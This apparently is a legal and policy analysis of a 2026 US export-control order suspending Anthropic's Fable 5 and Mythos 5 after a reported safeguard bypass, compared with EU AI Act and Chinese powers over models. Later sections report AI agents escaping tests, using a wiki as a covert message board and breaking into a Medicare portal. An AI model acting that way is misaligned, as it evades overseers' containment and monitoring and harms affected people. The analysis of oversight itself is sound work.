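Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. He told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico had a different version, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If Politico is right, officials were already checking the model after release, whereas in the account from Herrera and Nolan's sources, they learned of the bypass by chance.

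The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no warning before Friday, when officials gave it 90 minutes. The 90 minutes could have been the end of a longer effort, but a longer effort would contradict the claim that nobody had raised a national security threat earlier.

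Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it considered the flaws described there minor and already known. A senior White House official countered that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

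The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, denied any link with China. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Amazon's bypass did not involve.

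### The export-control letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian technologies need a licence before a company can send them abroad. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that particular exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China.

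The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

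The regulations also treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa, for example, counts as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to foreign nationals with permanent residence in the United States.

This rule does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided the customer received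 no source code or technology. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like a transfer. But under the regulations, giving a program's compiled code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that distillation should be treated the same way.

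Officials could have relied on narrower theories. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls apply most easily to a model's weights. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff but not ordinary users. The department could also have argued that some of the models' answers are controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a regulated hacking tool. That argument would fit the government's concern about cyberattacks much better, but the letter restricts the models and doesn't identify any controlled tool that their answers would help build.

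Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that he thought the legal authority was plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI later told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is easier to support now that the letter is public. The military-intelligence rule could justify keeping the models from a Chinese agency, but it is hard to see how it justifies barring a Canadian accountant.

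### What a court can review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's actions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a different statute on emergency economic powers protects from government bans. The second argument has a weakness, because the June letter did not rely on the emergency-powers statute.

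Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which allowed the government to argue that any challenge to them was moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department stopped denying its licence applications, and vacated the lower court's judgment. The government also argued mootness in a long dispute over files for 3D-printed guns (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D. Tex. 2023). An agency can therefore take a model offline for a few weeks and lift the order before a judge rules, leaving the legal question unresolved the next time it uses the power. Courts sometimes decide such cases anyway if the problem is likely to recur, and officials' later warnings about using the controls again would help a challenger argue that it is.

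### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine every user's nationality within hours. An internet address or a payment card may show where someone is, but neither shows citizenship or immigration status. Many people also use the model through another company's software, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

Even an accurate check of users' nationality and residence status would have left the company at legal risk. If Fable 5 had 10 million users in the United States and 5% were foreign nationals without permanent residence, a check that caught 99% of those 500,000 people would still let 5,000 through. Giving each of them access might count as an unlicensed export. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so shutting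 down completely was the only safe way to comply that evening.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Officials could have left out deemed exports. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration generally left them out of its controls on emerging technology because of the likely effect on American business. Anthropic could then have blocked users by location. Some people abroad would have disguised their location, but users in the United States could have kept the model.

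Nationality was no longer the main test in the second letter, which exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic already knew on 12 June which organisations had Mythos 5, so officials could have used such a list for that model from the start and removed any partner they distrusted.

### The case for acting first

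On 12 June, officials did not know whether Amazon's researchers had unlocked only harmless responses that Fable 5 blocks or had found a way to its most dangerous capabilities. Skilled attackers may get much more out of a minor bypass within days, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A company can reverse the suspension of a hosted model if the alarm proves false, unlike the damage from a successful attack on a bank.

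According to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning." If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or pull the model, officials had also tried the milder option first.

Let *p* be the probability that the bypass exposes dangerous skills, *H* the expected harm per day if it does, and *C* the cost per day of a shutdown. Suspending the model is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is 50 times *C*, a probability above 2% is enough, so officials who thought there was a 10% chance of a serious bypass would be right to suspend it before they were sure.

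The same calculation limits how long a suspension should last. If three days of testing reduced the probability from 10% to 0.5%, the expected harm per day would fall to a quarter of the daily cost, and officials should lift the order. These figures are invented, and *H* would be hard to estimate in practice. But officials who suspend a model because its risk is uncertain have to revise that decision as the uncertainty changes, and the June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

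*H* should also include only the harm that the model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced Amazon's results. If Chinese military intelligence could get the same answers from a Chinese model, denying it that particular use of Fable 5 achieved very little. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government could have repeated its test, probably within days, by giving other models the same code and prompts. The government has published no such comparison.

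### The objections

The evidence for the order is not public. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based not on a phone call but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards, and without CAISI's assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether it supported the order.

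The letter also gave Anthropic no factual explanation. According to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, it cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but a developer cannot fix that risk without knowing which fault creates it. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked for the technical evaluations, the date officials first raised their concerns, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not need one.

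The risk of spreading the attack was a reason not to publish it, but not a reason to withhold a written account from Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguards and said it already had the report.

The order was also much broader than the reported problem. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but the order stopped people from using the model for legal research or medicine as well. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Mythos 5's partners also lost a defensive tool. According to Steptoe, security leaders including Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders".

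A narrower order could have required Anthropic to widen the classifier that blocks cyber requests and to send more of those requests to the older Opus 4.8, as Anthropic eventually did to get Fable 5 restored. That order would have left other uses alone and been much easier to defend, though officials might reasonably have wanted a full shutdown for the first day or two while Anthropic built and tested the fix.

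The free-speech objection is less certain. Bullock notes that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. People also use models to write, argue and find information. The Cato Institute warns that a future administration could use the same power against a company whose model it considers "too woke" or biased. In June the government could have replied that it was restricting a hacking tool, regardless of the views in its output. That reply would be strong for an order limited to hacking, but it is weaker for an order that cut off every use of the model, including writing political essays.

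### Were Anthropic's commitments conditions?

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also made four commitments:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test new safeguards, share its threat intelligence before publication, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created.
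- It will set up teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also promised to have a team monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. None of the four commitments includes a minimum testing period, an amount of computing power, or a consequence if the company fails to meet it.

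Anthropic describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's letter of 26 June makes them look more like part of a bargain. In it, he notes the company's promise to cooperate with officials on standards and releases for the two models, finds the safeguards appropriate, and lifts the licence requirement for the listed organisations. DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes the new safeguards as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. However, Lutnick's statement of 30 June attributes the full withdrawal of the licence requirement to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models now presented.

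The new classifier was probably a condition in practice, because the bypass was the government's stated complaint and the controls ended after Anthropic had dealt with it. The commitments seem to have helped, but no public document makes the withdrawal of the controls depend on them. Whether they were a condition would matter in a later dispute. If Anthropic gave CAISI one week with its next model, officials might consider that a broken promise, while Anthropic might consider it ordinary cooperation. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements or the list of approved organisations, so he could act whether or not the commitments were a condition.

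### Other ways to pressure one company

The Pentagon had already used a different power against Anthropic. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No American business had been given that label before. The label barred the military from using the models, and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using them.

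Anthropic sued in March. In its complaint, which the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026) reproduces, Anthropic accuses the executive branch of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". It also says Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk.

A company given a supply-chain label loses government business and some contractors' business, but can still sell its products to everyone else. The export-control letter affected every customer within hours. Both measures pressure a company to accept terms that no statute imposes.

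The earlier dispute made the June order look suspicious to many observers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever". Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. That would be a legitimate reason to treat Anthropic differently if the government had published comparable tests. Officials also lifted the order after 18 days, while the court fight over the label continued, which is some evidence against pure retaliation. The public record is not enough to conclude that the order was retaliation or to rule out that the dispute influenced it.

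Officials have since said they could use export controls again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the June executive order, even though that pathway is voluntary. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, said the administration would likely impose controls on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute.

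A threat tied to cooperation is a poor safety rule, because a company's cooperation doesn't show whether its model is safe. The threat may also leave officials less informed. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the June order could discourage developers from being open with the government. Outside researchers might also hesitate to report a bypass if doing so would likely end everyone's access to the model, including their own.

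### What an emergency order should specify

Days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find it unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. The order included that power but few of the protections. The time limits and test requirements in the table are illustrative.

| Element | A workable order | The June order |
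|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bypass that gives attackers serious new abilities, or confirmed use of the model in a major attack | No: it cited a general risk of diversion |
| Evidence | A written technical report to the developer within 24 hours, with secret parts for cleared staff, and a comparison with other available models | No: Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| Scope | The functions and users that create the danger, or the whole model if nothing narrower works | Partly: it named two models but covered every use and all foreign nationals |
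| Duration | 72 hours, renewable for a week at a time if new evidence supports it | No end date on the public record |
| Appeal | A decision within days by a judge or panel who can see classified evidence | No special appeal on the public record; a customer went to court |
| Restoration | A named test, a named official who decides, and a deadline for the decision | No: the second letter referred to "appropriate safeguards" without defining them |

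A set level on an independently scored severity scale could trigger a suspension, but a reliable score may not be available in the first hours. Officials should then be able to suspend the model based on a credible report, provided the suspension expires unless tests confirm the danger.

Short deadlines would also require CAISI to have staff and computing power ready to test a bypass over a weekend, which would be difficult on its present budget. Without those resources, officials might renew every suspension order because they had not finished testing. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would prevent that, although it might occasionally put a dangerous model back on sale too soon.

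Congress would probably have to create the appeal, because BIS cannot give courts powers that the export-control statute withholds. BIS could adopt much of the rest itself. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it publish a control in a temporary category of its export list. Other developers could then check whether their models have those features. They would still need to know how to respond to a bypass, so the restoration test should also be public, except for any working attack.

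Under such rules, officials could have ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block the kind of request Amazon reported, or to suspend Fable 5 if it could not do so that night. Existing partners could have kept access to Mythos 5, except any that officials had specific grounds to distrust. By 15 June CAISI would have had to report whether weaker models gave the same answers and whether testers could extend the bypass technique. The order would have lapsed that day unless the bypass proved serious and officials renewed the order with a written reason, which Anthropic could challenge.

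## Using statutory powers in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both give officials legal powers over individual models, including the power to keep them off the market. The EU lets developers test their models first and checks their work later, while Chinese officials test public services before launch, mostly for forbidden content.

### A model with systemic risk under the AI Act

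An American company that trains a model above the AI Act's compute threshold and wants to sell it in Europe must notify the Commission under Article 52. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will, so it may arrive during training. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The company does not need the Commission's permission to start selling the model.

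It does have duties. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider evaluates the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.
- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
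- It records serious incidents and reports them without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines.
- It protects the model and the computers that run it against attack.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This list is much wider than the cyber threshold in the American order of June 2026, but the company chooses and runs the first tests itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

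**Documents.** If the European Commission has doubts about a company, it can start by using *Article 91* to demand the documents the company prepared under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

**Evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so only if the documents were not enough to assess compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, typically after an alert from the scientific panel. Officials therefore can't test a model merely because it is new. They must also give written reasons when they request access.

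Once they have a ground, they can get very deep access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools to inspect and change its internal state during a test. They can get every level of access that the company's own employees have, which is far more than CAISI is known to get. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the tests, so that a developer hosting the model does not learn secret test questions from its logs.

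The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert in writing. Recent contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

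Under Article 93, the European Commission can take three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there). It can order mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

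The first kind of order does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties, and an order to mitigate requires a finished evaluation. An order to withdraw only has to be necessary and appropriate, so on paper the harshest measure is the easiest to impose. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality should stop officials from recalling a model when a better classifier would be enough.

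The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can then make these commitments binding, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German guide to these powers (Cornelißen, 2026). If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen a closed case. Anthropic's four promises after the June suspension carried no such consequence.

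Model providers get some of their procedural rights from Regulation 2019/1020, an older product safety law that Article 94 applies to them (Springlex, *Article 94*). The regulation requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it has. The company normally gets at least ten working days to be heard before the measure is taken. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

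**Fines.** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers for ignoring an order under Article 93 or refusing access for an evaluation, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*.

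Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Only then can the company see the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted documents but may not share them with the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so the Court can cancel a fine or change its amount. The Court can also review every other decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

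### Acting in an emergency

The full sequence could take many months, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and the Commission must find that the company appears to have broken the Act.

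The second condition would have mattered if the Commission had faced the bypass of Fable 5 that led to the American export controls in June. The American order did not require a breach of any safety duty, but the Commission would have had to find an infringement, and a successful jailbreak is not in itself an infringement. Officials would have had to point to something like poor risk assessment or inadequate mitigation under Article 55. That would have been difficult if the company could show that expert testers had attacked the safeguards for days, but much easier if the company had ignored a known bypass.

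The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures. A company could ask the Court to suspend one, but the Commission need not renew it every week or specify the test for ending it. EU procedure, with its written grounds and access to a court, would have corrected some of the faults of the June order, but not its lack of an end date.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. By December, the Commission had publicly used only the first of them, the power to request information.

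The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, who may have seen some of the letters as a lawyer for providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

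Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office's safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She called outside testing an obligation under the Act, but Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without saying that outsiders must do it. The call for independent evaluators comes from the voluntary code of practice, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that good internal tests are enough.

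Meanwhile, the Commission was learning about break-ins by AI agents. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the incident report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Four days later Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

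On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

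The Office has also opened an anonymous inbox where staff and contractors can report a developer, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to complain about its provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Including contractors is useful because they often run the tests in which agents misbehave. But the inbox hides only the sender's name, and in a small testing team the employer may still guess who wrote.

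Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order or a fine.

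This is slow compared with the American order, which came three days after Fable 5's launch. But most of the incidents were already over, so the Commission had less reason to hurry, and written answers would make a later decision easier to defend in court. The delay would be harder to justify if the answers showed that similar tests were still running without better containment. The Commission also may not have been ready to run its own evaluation. In September it was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

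### The long wait for Mythos

EU officials negotiated through the spring and summer for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They had obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, but access to Mythos needed US approval, and the US government at first opposed giving foreign governments access, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

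In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. The American export controls in June complicated the talks further. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

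The Commission could not have demanded access to Mythos before 2 August, because its powers had not taken effect. After that date it could have tried to use Article 92, but it would have needed one of the two grounds and had to show that the Act covered a model available only to selected partners. Negotiation was probably quicker. Unlike a formal decision under Article 92, it also let Anthropic influence the terms and decide which version Europe received.

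### China's registration system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including most general chatbots, need a security assessment and registration. In practice, they cannot lawfully launch without them.

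The company first tests its own service or pays someone else to do it. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out what it must show. A national standard that took over much of the document came into force in November 2025. The 2024 version contains three tests of the service's answers, with these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
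|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test uses questions that the service should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive. Neither the AI Act nor the American order sets a limit on wrongful refusals.

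The company submits its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials review the file and test the service, then pass it to the national office for a decision. Apps that only call a model already on the register go through a simpler process at the local office. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services.

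The rules do not give companies a dependable timetable. One developer in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that it had failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the process took months. Even with published pass marks, companies evidently still have to guess what will pass if officials also use their own questions.

Supervision continues after registration. When a company finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and ask about its training data and algorithms. If a company refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service. They also remove products in large campaigns. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first phase of one campaign, whose targets included unregistered services, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

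### Content control and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese tests cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computers or help build a biological weapon.

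TC260-003 tells companies to watch for longer-term dangers, including malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception of humans and self-replication. But it sets no test questions or pass marks for these dangers, so a company could pass the numerical tests without checking whether its model can attack a network.

An average pass mark is also a poor test for severe harm. If 1,000 questions are spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A service could give unacceptable answers to every question on three of the risks, about 97 in all, and still score above 90%. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, because even one such answer can be too many.

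The tests are also run on the finished service with its filters on. A model that could explain how to exploit a software flaw passes if it refuses to do so. British and American testers, by contrast, often switch the safeguards off. The Chinese method is right for an official worried about what citizens will read, since citizens see only the filtered answers. It is much less informative about open-weight models, including several leading Chinese ones, because users can remove the refusals.

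Some Chinese experts want stricter oversight. In a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming before deployment for models that could cause widespread, hard-to-reverse harm. They also recommend setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a model down. These recommendations do not change what a company must show to register.

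### The three systems side by side

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Interim Measures of 2023 and technical standards | Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409; export-control law in June 2026 |
| Timing | Duties can start during training; officials have so far acted after release | Before public launch, with inspections afterwards | Before release if the developer agrees; retesting possible later |
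| Who tests | The developer, then the AI Office or its experts if they have grounds | The developer or a contractor, then officials | The developer and CAISI; the NSA for the cyber threshold |
| Power to block | Yes, within the EU | Yes, for public services in China | No general power; officials used export controls against released models |
| Reasons given | Written grounds required | Published standards, but one developer got no clear reason for failing | A general risk of diversion, with no public technical evidence |
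| Appeal | Court of Justice | General administrative law; no special appeal in the Measures | No enforceable rights under the order; limited review of export controls |

Of the EU, China and the United States, the EU does the most, at least on paper, to let developers know the rules in advance. Only China routinely requires officials to test a model before launch. The United States has probably examined more dangerous models before release than the other two, because the leading developers are American and agreed to it.

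### Models that officials cannot reach

A developer can avoid most of the AI Act by keeping a model out of Europe. Europeans would lose the model's benefits, but a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. A recall has the same weakness, since it removes the model only from the EU market. Officials could check that a company hosting a model had blocked European users, but they could do very little about copies of open weights.

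American law may also block European testers' access to a model. If an order like the June export controls were in force when the Commission demanded access under Article 92, the company could face an EU fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. Europe's ability to use its legal power would then depend on a licence from the US government, much as its negotiations over Mythos did.

The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The incidents of 2026 mostly happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

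The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Bloomberg's sources likewise say that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is good if the model that misbehaved was already on sale in Europe, but much weaker for an unreleased model, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. According to the recital, the exemption for purely internal use also does not apply when that use affects people's rights, which might cover an agent that takes personal data. But recitals only guide courts in reading the law and create no duties of their own.

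In the EU, notification under Article 52 might alert officials to a powerful model while it is still in training. If its developer then kept the model for its own staff and never sold it, the Commission would have no clear power to test it or stop its use. China's Interim Measures leave the same gap, because they exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

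## Turning single cases into standing rules

The EU and China wrote general rules first and then applied them to individual models. American officials, by contrast, dealt with Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in 2026 while they were still arguing over the general rules. By December they had an executive order and a voluntary accord, but Congress had not passed any of several competing bills.

### How 90 days became 30

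On 20 May 2026, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an official who said that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and make the United States lose its lead over China.

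The leaked draft let developers give the government a model up to 90 days before release. The order that Trump signed privately on 2 June allows up to 30 days, but some industry officials had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable change, a consulting role for the commerce secretary. The draft already contained the classified NSA threshold and the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

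The shorter window still makes a practical difference. Epoch AI estimates that a leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, and 90 days is almost twice that. A 90-day window would also have strained the testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers who kept each model for 90 days would have about six at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

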